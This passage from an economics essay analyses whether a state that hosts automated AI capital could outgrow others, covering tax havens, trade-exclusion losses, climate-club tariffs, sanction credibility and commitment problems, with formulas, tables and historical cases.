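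In one economic model, American growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950. In the model's extreme case, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth could be much faster. They model research in several sectors, where progress in one raises productivity in the others and higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's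 model can also produce explosive growth, so the disagreement is largely about how soon machines take over the last human tasks.

Survey forecasts are closer to Jones and Tonetti's slower case. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median forecast for American growth was 2.5 percent a year among economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, specialist forecasters and the public alike. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) gives a forecast of 3.5 percent by 2050 if AI progress is extremely rapid. These forecasts are already somewhat dated, since the Forecasting Research Institute stopped collecting them in February 2026. But if the forecasts are right, Davidson's argument fails, because at 3.5 percent growth a leader 14 years ahead is only 1.6 times as large as the country behind it.

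In a note to the essay, Trammell himself suggests that new kinds of goods might slow or even block the acceleration, though he thinks they are unlikely to do so permanently. In the conversation with Imas and Patel, he described Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, as the value of computation halving every 18 months. By the same reasoning, a country with a hundred times as many robots may not have a hundred times the income, because each robot may be worth much less. The extra robots might still add more to its military strength than to its measured income.

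### What a tax haven would need

A tax haven starts small, grows by attracting other people's machines and has to stay open to them, whereas Davidson's leader starts out large, grows from its own output and guards its technology. In his equation, a small economy does worst. If a haven starts with 1 percent of world output and the rest of the world trades as one bloc, the bloc's output becomes infinite before the haven has grown by much more than 1 percent.

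The closest case in Davidson's work is an appendix about a single company that starts with $1 trillion of physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake the rest of the world in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. Davidson thought this probably wouldn't happen right after AI reaches human level, though he later found it more plausible if AI software has already gone through a burst of rapid improvement by then.

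A haven is unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world from its own resources, so most of its growth has to come from capital flowing in from abroad. To end up with more than half of the world's capital, it must attract more than half of all new investment for long enough. Suppose it starts with 1 percent of the world's capital and attracts 60 percent of new investment, while machines lose 30 percent of their value a year. It would hold more than half of the world's capital after about five years if the world total grows at 5 percent a year, and in under two years if the total doubles annually.

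The haven would also need land and electricity for all this capital. In the slower case, the capital on its territory grows 64-fold in five years, and in the faster case about 170-fold in 21 months. Few small countries could provide enough of both.

So Trammell and Patel do not have to assume everything Davidson does. A haven that keeps attracting most new investment can outgrow the rest with a constant growth rate, and it does not need to guard its technology. The spread of technology even helps it, because investors bring their best designs with them. But it does need machines that work without people. If weak links persist, a haven might host most of the world's chips while countries with more workers still produce most of what those chips help to make.

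The argument fits the United States better than any haven, because the United States already hosts most AI compute and produces a quarter of world output, while a haven produces a fraction of a percent. But small states have the strongest revenue motive to defect, and they are the least able to outgrow the countries that would punish them.

### Hosting capital and owning it

A country that hosts machines adds their output to its gross domestic product (GDP), but the income goes to whoever owns them. Suppose foreign investors have $1 trillion of machines in a haven, and these earn $200 billion a year after wear and tear. The haven taxes the machines at 1 percent of their value each year, and local landowners and energy suppliers receive another 1 percent. The haven's government and people get $20 billion in total. The other $180 billion belongs to the foreign owners, and their home states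 may still tax it. Even the payments for land and energy may leave the country if foreigners own those resources. Trammell and Patel note that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

The haven could save its $20 billion a year and buy machines of its own. Suppose it saves everything it receives, and the foreign owners reinvest everything they keep. After *t* years, the value of its machines as a multiple of theirs is

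exp(*qt*) − 1

where *q* is the fraction of the foreign machines' value that the haven takes each year. At 2 percent, the haven owns 22 percent as much as the foreigners after ten years and catches up with them after 35. The return on the machines drops out of the formula because both sides earn it. Faster growth helps the haven only if it can charge more for land and energy. If machines earned 100 percent a year and land and energy still took a twentieth of that, *q* would be 6 percent and the haven would catch up in less than 12 years. It could also catch up sooner by raising its tax, but the low tax is what attracted the machines.

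Trammell, Imas and Patel drew a similar distinction when discussing what poorer countries should do about AI. Patel summed up their advice as buying a share of the AI economy rather than retraining workers or getting data centres built at home. Trammell agreed that buying should come first but would not rely on it alone.

A host country's one advantage over the owners is that its police and army can reach the machines. Whether this gives it power depends partly on what it can seize. If it took $1 trillion of AI chips that depreciated at 30 percent a year, they would be worth about $170 billion after five years, and it would then need to get new ones. Factories that can build their own replacements would be much more valuable to seize, since the country would own a stock of machines that grows by itself.

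A host country that seizes factories would also need the machines in them to keep working. A company that runs its factories with its own AI could stop updating the software, or train the AI to refuse to work for anyone who seizes it. Davidson raises the related question of whether American companies could instruct their AIs not to help foreign firms copy new technology. If companies can control their AIs in these ways, the host may be left with buildings and idle equipment.

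A further difficulty is that the haven could gain military power. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill, discusses how an economy twice the size of its rival's could give a country a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. That is plausible for a country that develops its own technology. But a haven full of foreign-owned factories would have the output without the lead, because the owners' home countries would have the same designs. It could still order the factories to make weapons, and might be able to make more than any other country.

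Investors would be reluctant to put self-reproducing factories in a country that could seize them, unless they trusted its courts or kept control of the software. A haven has to convince the owners that it will never use the factories as a source of power, and the more convincing it is, the less it can threaten the countries that exclude it. The United States hardly faces this problem, because American companies own most of the compute it hosts.

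## What exclusion costs the defector and the excluders

A state that attracts capital by leaving a regime has to weigh that gain against what it loses by being excluded. The excluders also lose, because a trade ban stops their own purchases from the state and sales to it. Which side loses more depends mainly on each side's size and how easily it can replace what the other sold it.

### The cost of losing all trade

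Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a wide class of trade models, a country that loses all its trade loses this fraction of its real income:

1 − *L*^(1/*e*)

*L* is the share of the country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The trade elasticity, *e*, measures how readily buyers switch between domestic and imported goods. If *e* is 5, a 1 percent rise in the cost of importing reduces imports by about 5 percent relative to purchases of domestic goods.

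The formula is easiest to derive in the simplest of these models, where each country makes one good using only labour, and buyers treat goods from different countries as imperfect substitutes. The share of spending that goes to the home good, *L*, is (*p*/*P*)^(−*e*), where *p* is the good's price and *P* is an average price for everything people buy. Wages are proportional to *p*, so real income is proportional to *p*/*P*, which equals *L*^(−1/*e*). Without trade, people buy only the home good, so *L* and *p*/*P* are both 1. Losing trade therefore lowers real income from *L*^(−1/*e*) to 1, which is the loss in the formula.

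Imports made up 7 percent of total US expenditure in 2000, so *L* was 93 percent. Arkolakis and colleagues took an elasticity range of 5 to 10 from earlier research. Within that range, losing all trade would have reduced US real income by only 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

*L* is so high partly because distance, borders and tariffs make imports more expensive. Without these costs, people everywhere would buy the same mix of goods. A bloc that made a quarter of the world's output would spend a quarter of its income on its own goods, so *L* would equal its share of world output. The table applies the formula to two such blocs, with *e* = 5 and the excluders still trading freely among themselves.

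| Defector's share of world output | Defector's loss of real income | Excluders' loss of real income |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 54% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 90% | 2% | 37% |

The first row is close to the situation of today's tax havens, and in the last row the positions are reversed.

### The parity point

At the parity point, exclusion would cost the excluders the same share of their income as it would cost the defector. In the table, the defector reaches this point when it produces half of world output, which is also the share Davidson thinks a country needs to outgrow the rest.

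Trade costs make both losses much smaller but need not move the parity point. If trade balances, each side imports the same value from the other, which is a larger share of the smaller side's spending. Suppose the United States has a quarter of world output and imports make up 7 percent of its spending. The same value is 2.3 percent of everyone else's spending. With *e* = 5, exclusion then costs the United States 1.4 percent of its income and the others 0.5 percent of theirs.

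Exclusion can still deter a defector beyond the parity point if the defector would lose more from exclusion than it would gain by defecting. Suppose a low tax raises a country's income by 5 percent. In a world without trade costs, the loss from exclusion would exceed that gain until the defector had 77 percent of world output, although by then the excluders would lose 26 percent of their income. With realistic trade costs, exclusion may be too weak well before the parity point. The United States produces only a quarter of world output, but a 1.4 percent loss from exclusion would not stop it from pursuing a 5 percent gain.

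These numbers depend on strong simplifications. Labour is the only input in the model and cannot move abroad, trade always balances, and one elasticity covers every good. The formula also gives a one-time fall in income and leaves out growth.

Exclusion would also slow growth in an automated economy, because a country whose output buys less can build fewer machines. The larger side would grow faster, as in Davidson's model. In the earlier example, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year before wear and tear. If the defector has a quarter of world output, exclusion reduces the value of its output by 24 percent and its growth falls to about 15 percent, while the excluders' growth falls only to about 19 percent. If the defector has 90 percent of world output, its growth barely changes and the excluders' growth falls below 13 percent.

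The assumption of balanced trade fails for a haven full of foreign-owned machines, because the haven sends most of its output abroad as profit. The haven in the earlier example received only $20 billion of the $200 billion a year that its machines earned. If the excluders banned payments to and from the haven, their own investors would lose the other $180 billion a year, which the haven could keep. Even if the machines' output were worth 70 percent less to the haven without trade, the remaining $60 billion would be three times what it received before. This gain would end when the machines wore out unless the haven could replace them.

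### Inputs that are hard to replace

A single elasticity for all goods does not show how much particular inputs matter, but the formula can be extended to several industries. If a fixed fraction *b* of a country's spending goes to an industry, losing all imports in that industry multiplies real income by *L*^(*b*/*e*), where *L* and *e* are the values for that industry alone.

Suppose an industry accounts for 2 percent of a country's spending and 99 percent of its goods come from abroad. If *e* is 5, losing those imports costs the country 1.8 percent of its income. If buyers can hardly switch and *e* is 1, the loss is 8.8 percent, more than four times what the country spent on the industry's goods. The loss would be larger if the rest of the economy could not run without those goods.

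A chokepoint is an input that few states supply and others cannot quickly replace. The best-known example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on computer chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only firm that sells the machines, although the Netherlands produces only about 1 percent of world economic output. The Dutch government has blocked their export to China since 2019. Chinese engineers reportedly had their own prototype by 2025 but had not made working chips with it by the end of that year.

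Production of advanced chips and memory is almost as concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Although TSMC already knew how to make the chips, it took more than four years to get from announcing its first Arizona factory, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024.

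China's chokepoint is rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric motors and robots. China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals, and within about two months some carmakers had stopped production lines. It announced wider controls in October, then suspended them for a year as part of a deal in which the United States cut tariffs. After a similar disruption during a dispute with China in 2010, Japan took more than a decade to reduce China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent.

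Energy is usually easier to replace because many countries sell it. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 percent in 2021 to about 19 percent in 2024. The change was still expensive, and in August 2022 European gas prices rose to more than ten times their usual level.

Chokepoints, or inputs that the other side can't easily replace, shift the parity point. Giving each side its own elasticity in the formula shows roughly how far. If the excluders control such inputs, so that the defector's elasticity is 2 and theirs is 5, the two losses are equal only when the defector has 65 percent of world output. If the defector controls them instead and the elasticities are swapped, the losses are equal when it has 35 percent.

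A country excluded from the regime may also be able to cut off supplies that its members need. A regime without the United States might include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, which together could deny the United States lithography machines, chips and memory. But the Dutch company ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced lithography machines in California, and the United States could withhold those in return. Both sides might then be unable to build new advanced chip factories, and the outcome would depend on which side first replaced what it had lost.

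### Whether fast growth makes a cutoff easier to bear

Davidson accepts that no country can make everything it needs. In Forethought's article on whether one country could outgrow the rest, he imagines the United States having to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it could produce more chips. He still thinks a country close to economic dominance might accept the loss from ending trade. In his example, the United States has more than half of world output when it stops trading, and every country's output falls to a third of its previous level. The United States still has more than half of what remains and can outgrow the others.

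Davidson's main reason is that fast growth shortens the recovery. An economy that loses two-thirds of its output has to double about 1.6 times to get it back. That takes 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent history, but 19 months if it doubles every year and 11 days if it doubles every week. He also thinks a country might avoid the sudden loss by reducing trade gradually, so that its output keeps rising but more slowly than it could have. Or it could use its ability to manage alone to negotiate a deal that spares it the loss.

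This reply assumes that the economy can keep growing without the missing input. If it can't, fast growth elsewhere makes the cutoff more harmful to the defector. Suppose a defector hosts half of the world's AI compute and then loses access to new chips. If its existing chips keep running and the excluders' compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the recent world rate, the defector's share falls to 23 percent after one year and 8 percent after two.

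If a country's growth stops for *R* years while it replaces an input, and its rivals double their output every *D* years, it falls behind them by a factor of 2^(*R*/*D*). A ten-year delay matters little when *D* is 30, because the factor is only 1.26. When *D* is 1, the same delay raises the factor to about 1,000, and the country would have to replace the input within a year to limit it to 2. So the reply works only if AI shortens the time needed to replace an input about as much as it shortens the time economies take to double.

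Capable AI might help a defector replace the input it lost sooner, since it could speed up engineering as well as production. But the Dutch and Taiwanese examples suggest that replacement takes years of trial and error on physical equipment, which may be harder to accelerate than design. A defector could also prepare by stockpiling chips or building its own factories before it left the regime. The excluders would then have a reason to act early, while their control of the input still mattered.

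### What it means for the excluders to be weaker

Trammell and Patel argue that the excluders would end up as the weaker side. They could be weaker in market size, control of inputs or military force, and a state can be strong in one of these without being strong in the others. The Netherlands has a small market and modest armed forces but controls a vital machine. A haven full of robot factories could have an enormous output and still depend on imported chips. Russia produces only about 2 percent of world output, but it has nuclear weapons and could threaten Europe's gas supply.

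Fast growth directly increases a defector's market size, which is what the parity point measures. It increases the defector's control of inputs more slowly, because the defector has to learn to make things that its own machines may need in order to multiply. A defector with 60 percent of world output could therefore be past the parity point and still unable to withstand an embargo on chips.

A trade model leaves out military force. A defector could threaten to attack the states that exclude it, and exclusion would then risk far more harm to them than the loss of trade. The excluders could use their navies to intercept smuggled chips, but the threat of attack may still give them reason to fear a militarily strong defector that is well below the parity point.

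### Tariffs that make countries join

Countries can exclude a defector with a penalty milder than a complete trade ban. Economists have studied one in climate policy, where each country would like the others to reduce their emissions while it avoids the expense. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group.

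A moderate tariff can benefit the countries that impose it. When a large market buys less, foreign sellers lower their prices, and for small tariffs this gain is roughly proportional to the rate. The tariff also prevents some worthwhile trade, and that loss rises with the square of the rate. In an invented example, a tariff of *t* percent brings a club 2*t* − 0.1*t*² billion dollars. The club gains most at 10 percent, breaks even at 20 percent and loses $150 billion at 50 percent. A club can thus gain from a low tariff even though it would lose heavily from a complete ban.

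Nordhaus simulated the proposal with 15 countries and regions, four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton, and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices up to $25, a 2 percent tariff brought in every region. At $50, a 5 percent tariff achieved more than 90 percent of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not bring in every region.

In his example of the American decision, the other rich countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4 percent tariff, it is $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Of that $52.3 billion change, $15.6 billion comes from avoiding the club's tariff and $36.7 billion from trade gains as a member, because the United States can charge the remaining outsiders the tariff. So most of the incentive in this case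 is a reward for joining, and that reward shrinks as the number of outsiders falls.

High carbon prices are hard to enforce because the cost of complying rises faster than the penalty. In the simple version of Nordhaus's model, the cost of reducing emissions rises with the square of the reduction, so a cut four times as deep costs 16 times as much, while the damage from the tariff stays the same. An AI regime would probably face a similar limit. A penalty that could support a 3 percent tax on compute capital might be too weak to support a 10 percent tax.

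Nordhaus's payoffs also stay the same from one period to the next, so the model leaves out a defector's growth.

### When outsiders retaliate

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not impose tariffs of their own, and proposed changing trade law to forbid this. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, dropped that assumption and found that penalties can then destroy a small club.

Their simple model has *N* equal countries, with members and outsiders charging each other the same tariff. Suppose each tariff war costs each participant a net 1 unit. With 15 countries and a club of five, every member is in a tariff war with ten outsiders. A member that leaves is in a tariff war with only the four remaining members, so leaving saves it 6 units. In a club of 12, a member is in a tariff war with three outsiders but would face 11 members if it left, so leaving costs it 8 units. Leaving neither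 saves nor costs a member anything when the club has (*N* + 1)/2 countries, or eight out of 15. Penalties help to hold larger clubs together but drive members out of smaller ones.

Hagen and Schneider reached a conclusion close to the parity point, but in a different way. In both cases, a country does better on the side with more of the world's trade.

Hagen and Schneider then simulated every possible club among 15 regions, using actual trade data. Penalties helped a club only if it covered well over 50 percent of world output. When each ton of emissions caused $50 of global climate damage, the club that could survive without tariffs covered only 32 percent, so adding penalties would have made it collapse. With a 1 percent tariff and retaliation, no club survived. With tariffs of 6 percent or more, a club of all 15 regions was stable, but so was having no club.

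Penalties turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, as in the earlier payoff table. In the published 2021 version, Hagen and Schneider concluded that a climate club that uses trade sanctions needs both Europe and the United States as members.

A more recent model, in Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (2025), gives a more hopeful result. It also lets outsiders retaliate, but it assumes that a few core members commit to the club at the start. Members charge outsiders whichever trade taxes benefit members most, and these are much higher than Nordhaus's. The combined effect of the import and export taxes is typically about 17 percent. The table shows the highest carbon price at which every country still joins.

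| Core members | Highest carbon price per ton | Reduction in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

When the European Union and the United States form the core, Canada, Brazil, South Korea and Turkey join early because they trade heavily with it. Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the remaining countries. China joins only after Japan, Mexico and others have, and India and Australia join last.

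The contrast with Hagen and Schneider's results seems to come largely from the core's commitment. In their model, any member can leave at any time, so a small club falls apart before it can attract others. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour have core members stay through the early rounds and check only that these members end up better off than before the club existed. They also assume that leaving the club damages a country's reputation, but confirm that their final result does not depend on this assumption.

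If this model is a good guide to an AI regime, the excluders would keep some power even if they fell below half of world output. Outsiders that decide separately can each face a much larger bloc, even if together they would be stronger than the core. A weaker core can still enforce an agreement, but at a lower rate. In the model, removing the United States and China from the core cuts the carbon price it can enforce from $89 to $36. Both countries still join the club in the end, however, so this result does not cover a very large defector that stays outside.

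*Paris after Trump* (Böhringer and Rutherford, 2017) examines one such defector, the United States, after it announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. In the paper's model, Europe and China charge tariffs on the carbon emitted in making American goods. If the United States does not retaliate, these tariffs might leave it worse off than staying in the agreement would. But if it can retaliate with whatever tariffs on all European and Chinese goods benefit it most, it prefers to leave.

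If Europe and China then raise their own tariffs in return, the United States can lose more than it would by complying with the agreement. But China would do better to let the United States leave than to fight a tariff war, even though the model requires the remaining countries to cut their emissions further to make up for the American departure. In the 2011 data behind the model, trade equaled 50 percent of China's output but only 30 percent of America's.

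Europe and China together produced 37 percent of world output in those data, compared with 22 percent for the United States. As a single bloc they would have been the stronger side, but China had to bear its own losses. The balance could differ for AI capital because a defector would take part of the other countries' tax base, and they might accept a costlier trade war to keep that revenue.

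## Why the threat of exclusion may not be believed or may come too late

To deter a country from defecting, the other members must still be able and willing to punish it after it leaves. If China would rather let the United States leave a climate agreement than fight a tariff war, and the American government knows this, it has little reason to fear a threat of tariffs.

### How repetition makes a threat credible

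Repeated dealings can keep states in an agreement, as the earlier payoff table showed. For a general condition, let *c* be what a state gets each year while everyone keeps the common tax. Let *d* be what it gets in the year it undercuts the others, and *p* what it gets in every later year, once they punish it. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 next year. Keeping the tax is worth *c*/(1 − δ) in total, and undercutting is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). The state does at least as well by keeping the tax if

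δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*)

In the payoff table, where *c* is 3, *d* is 5 and *p* is 1, this gives a δ of one half, as found earlier. If exclusion lowers the defector's payoff by another 2 a year, *p* falls to −1 and a δ of one third is enough.

The condition is easy to meet when capital is not very mobile. In the earlier example, two states each collect $15 billion a year. When returns fell steeply, undercutting brought in $15.6 billion for a year and $10 billion a year afterwards, so a δ of only 0.11 keeps both states in the agreement. When returns fell a fifth as steeply, undercutting brought in $26 billion at first and would bring in $2 billion a year afterwards, so the required δ is 0.46. In the extreme case, a state that undercuts slightly takes all the capital. With *n* equal states, *d* is then *n* times *c* and *p* is zero, so δ has to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.9 for ten states.

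A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.96 passes even that test if the others respond within a year. But δ must cover the whole delay between defection and response. If the others take three years, δ is 0.96³, or about 0.88, and the government does better by undercutting.

Scholars have used arguments of this kind to explain how states cooperate without a world government, as the political scientist James Fearon recounts in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. The arguments also have some laboratory support. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had people play a prisoner's dilemma in which a random rule decided whether there would be another round. The prospect of further rounds made players less opportunistic, by about as much as theory predicts. But the payoffs in those games stayed the same from round to round.

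### What changes when the defector grows

These arguments rest on the folk theorem, which shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the punishment would. The standard form of the theorem assumes that they play the same game in every round.

A defector that keeps attracting capital changes the game, because exclusion hurts it less each year. If *p* rises from 1 to 2 in the payoff table, the required δ rises from one half to two-thirds. If *p* reaches 3, δ would have to be 1. Above that no amount of patience is enough, because the state is better off under punishment than it was in the regime. (General growth does not have this effect. If every payoff in the table doubles, the required δ stays the same.)

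Patience can make a state more likely to leave the regime. Suppose a state gets 3 a year if it stays. If it leaves, the others exclude it immediately and it gets 2 a year for five years, but by then it has outgrown them and gets 6 a year from then on. Let δ be the value it places on a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year. It gains by leaving if δ⁵ is more than one quarter, or δ is above about 0.76. A government with a δ of 0.7 therefore stays, while a more patient one with a δ of 0.96 leaves. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar reversal in a model of conflict over time. The rivals wasted more when they valued the future more and when their resources could grow faster.

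Repetition also fails to sustain cooperation when one round can disable a player. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but who would each most prefer to shoot the other in the back. The threat of retaliation cannot protect them, however much they care about the future, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. Members of a regime are in a milder version of this position once a defector has outgrown them, because they survive but can no longer do it much harm.

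act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, contrasts AI with fishing. Countries that overfish eventually empty the sea, so the gain from cheating shrinks and cooperation looks better with time. A lead in AI does not run out in this way and may compound. The essay concerns a race to build AI as capable as people, which on the most pessimistic view has only one round, because the winner's lead is permanent. Tax competition is slower than that. Capital moves over months or years, so the excluders have at least some time to respond.

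### How long the excluders have

Suppose all new investment goes to a defector that starts with a share *s* of the world's capital. With *g* for the growth rate of world capital and *d* now for depreciation, the earlier formula for the regime's shrinking share implies that the regime loses its majority after

ln(2(1 − *s*))/(*g* + *d*)

years. The table gives the result for three starting shares, with continuously compounded rates as before.

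| Growth | Depreciation | Defector starts with 1% | Defector starts with 10% | Defector starts with 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 13.7 years | 11.8 years | 8.1 years |
| 5% | 30% | 2 years | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 100% | 30% | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months |

The growth rate in the bottom row is already realistic for AI chips, since AI compute has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 120 percent. If every new chip went to a defector that started with 1 percent of the total, the defector would have a majority in five and a half months.

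No country could find electricity for that many chips so quickly, and some owners would stay in the regime anyway. If the defector attracts only a fraction φ of new investment, the regime keeps its majority for

ln((*φ* − *s*)/(*φ* − ½))/(*g* + *d*)

years, and keeps it for good if φ is one half or less. For the haven considered earlier, which starts with 1 percent and attracts 60 percent of new investment, this gives 14 months at the recent growth rate of AI compute, compared with about five years at 5 percent growth. If the defector is the United States, the regime has no majority of AI compute to lose.

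The losses from exclusion depend on output, however, so having a majority of capital does not put a country at the parity point. Suppose a country has half of the world's machines but only 1 percent of its workers. If capital earns a third of income, the country produces about 4.5 percent of world output. Its machines would also earn less than a twentieth of what machines earn elsewhere, so investors would have stopped sending them long before the country had half. If capital earns 95 percent of income and the country has 1 percent of all other inputs, the same machines produce 44 percent of world output. The formula is therefore a rough guide to the parity point only in an almost fully automated economy. Even there, if the excluders' control of essential inputs moved the parity point to 65 percent of world output, a defector that starts with 1 percent would take about 50 percent longer to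 reach it.

Past sanctions suggest that the excluders might use up anywhere from a few days to more than a year of this time. The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. But the American government spent more than a year trying to persuade the Council to sanction North Korea before the United States and North Korea reached a deal in 1994 (Drezner 2000, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*).

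Sanctions can also be slow to work after states agree to them. The Council banned trade with Yugoslavia in May 1992 and acknowledged six months later that the ban was not working. Enforcement then became stricter, with customs inspectors in Macedonia and a freeze on Serbian assets, but more than a thousand loaded trucks still passed between Macedonia and Serbia in a typical week. In Drezner's data on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990, the most common duration was less than a year, but the average was about five years.

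A year of diplomacy and six months of leaky enforcement would matter little if the excluders had 12 years, but would use up most of a 20-month window. In the fastest case in the table, the defector would have its majority before the excluders agreed on anything. A treaty that fixed the penalty in advance would save much of the negotiating time, but each state would still have to decide whether to impose it.

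### Why each excluder would rather leave the punishing to others

Suppose ten equal states have promised to exclude a defector. Each state that excludes it gives up $4 billion a year in trade but saves the regime $10 billion a year in tax revenue, $1 billion for each member. If all ten exclude it, each is $6 billion a year better off than if none do. But any one of them could gain another $3 billion a year by trading with the defector while the other nine exclude it. The excluders therefore face a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and the defector can make it worse by paying extra to any state that keeps trading.

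In 1980, President Jimmy Carter announced an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later, Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina pledged not to take advantage of the embargo. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25 percent more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its pledge. Australia and then Canada also increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office. A country that hosted much of the world's AI compute could similarly offer cheap computing to any state that abandoned the sanctions.

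Drezner used 110 cases of sanctions to test whether such coalitions usually fail. Targets tended to concede less when the sanctioning states cooperated more, unless an international organisation supported the sanctions, in which case they tended to concede more. Without that support, coalitions did worse than single states acting alone. Drezner attributes this to targets waiting for loose coalitions to fall apart. Smuggling does not seem to be the main reason, because larger coalitions imposed higher costs on the target with or without an organisation's support. Only ten of the cases involved significant cooperation, so the evidence on the largest coalitions is thin.

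In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin also finds that sanctions are more credible with the help of international institutions and a leading state willing to bear heavy costs. Drezner credits Martin with observing that each state gains more from taking part when more states do. That helps a coalition form, but it also means that one departure can set off others, as Argentina's did. If the United States defected, the regime would lose the country that has most often led sanctions.

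A coalition matters most to states that could not punish the defector alone. In a model of trade institutions, Maggi finds that a multilateral approach is particularly important when trade between pairs of countries is very unequal. A small state is in this position if it depends heavily on the defector's computing and sells the defector little that the defector needs.

Mertens's *Sanctions, Countersanctions, and Power* found that the sanctioning states were weaker than their target in 21 percent of sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005. Weaker states were less likely to carry out their threats. They also faced more retaliation, but mainly when they acted without an international organisation. The table gives Mertens's estimates of the risk that the target imposes sanctions in return.

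| Size of the sanctioning states' economy | Without an organisation's support | With an organisation's support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 times the target's | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Less than a third of the target's | 12.2% | 1.7% |

In 2015, the World Trade Organization authorised Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion of trade sanctions on the United States in a dispute over food labels. The American economy was almost seven times the size of theirs combined, but the United States did not retaliate.

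But a country cares far less about a labelling rule than about the policy that makes its economy grow, so a defector would presumably fight harder to keep that policy. Winning an organisation's support also takes time, which those threatening exclusion may not have.

### Punishments that the excluders want to end

Even if the excluding states stay united, they may want to end the punishment. In the payoff table, permanent punishment leaves both states with 1 a year, while returning to the common tax would give both 3, so both would gain by forgiving a defection. A state that expects to be forgiven is less deterred from defecting. If the punishment lasts one year, the defector gains 2 in the year it undercuts and loses 2 in the next, so any discounting makes undercutting worthwhile. If it lasts two years, it deters a state with a δ of at least 0.62.

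The excluders have no reason to stop if the punishment benefits them. Suppose the defector can return to the agreement only by keeping the tax for a year while its partner offers zero. The partner gets 5 that year instead of 3, so it will not want to be lenient. The defector gets 0 for a year and 3 a year after that, which is better than 1 a year forever if δ is at least one-third. This penalty deters the original defection if δ is at least two-thirds. A moderate tariff works similarly because a large bloc can profit from it.

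But this solution works only if the defector wants to come back. Once growth has raised its payoff outside the regime above 3, it will not accept a year with a payoff of 0 to return.

The excluders could also threaten to punish any member that keeps trading with the defector. Drezner doubts this would work, because once a member has broken ranks, the others have less incentive to carry out the threat, since cutting off another trading partner would add to their losses. Drezner expects inducements to work better, such as the payments that helped keep Jordan and Turkey in the sanctions against Iraq.

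### Why a rising state's promises may not be enough

A defector that expects to outgrow the others might offer them a deal, such as a promise to share its tax revenue in return for continued trade. Fearon's article on war explains why they might refuse.

In his model, two states repeatedly divide something that both want. Either can go to war over it, and the winner decides the division from then on. Both lose something by fighting, so there is always some lasting division that both would prefer to war. But if one state's chance of winning is about to rise, it will be able to demand more next year, and it cannot commit today not to. The declining state may therefore attack while it is still strong. This can happen even if neither state misjudges the other. The declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the settlement it would later have to accept.

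Fearon illustrates this with the First World War. German leaders were willing to risk a general war in 1914 partly because Russia's military power was growing. Russia might have promised to leave Austria's interests in the Balkans alone, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. In a tax regime, the excluders would fear having to accept whatever tax rate the defector chose.

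Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the speed of the change is decisive. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction *x* of everything at stake, and the rising state's chance of winning goes up by Δ from one year to the next. If both states are very patient, the declining state prefers to fight when

Δ > *x*/(1 − *x*)

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a sufficiently patient declining state fights when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. Patience again makes war more likely. When the chance rises from 30 to 70 percent, the declining state fights if its discount factor δ, which is higher for more patient states, is above 0.79 and gives way if it is lower.

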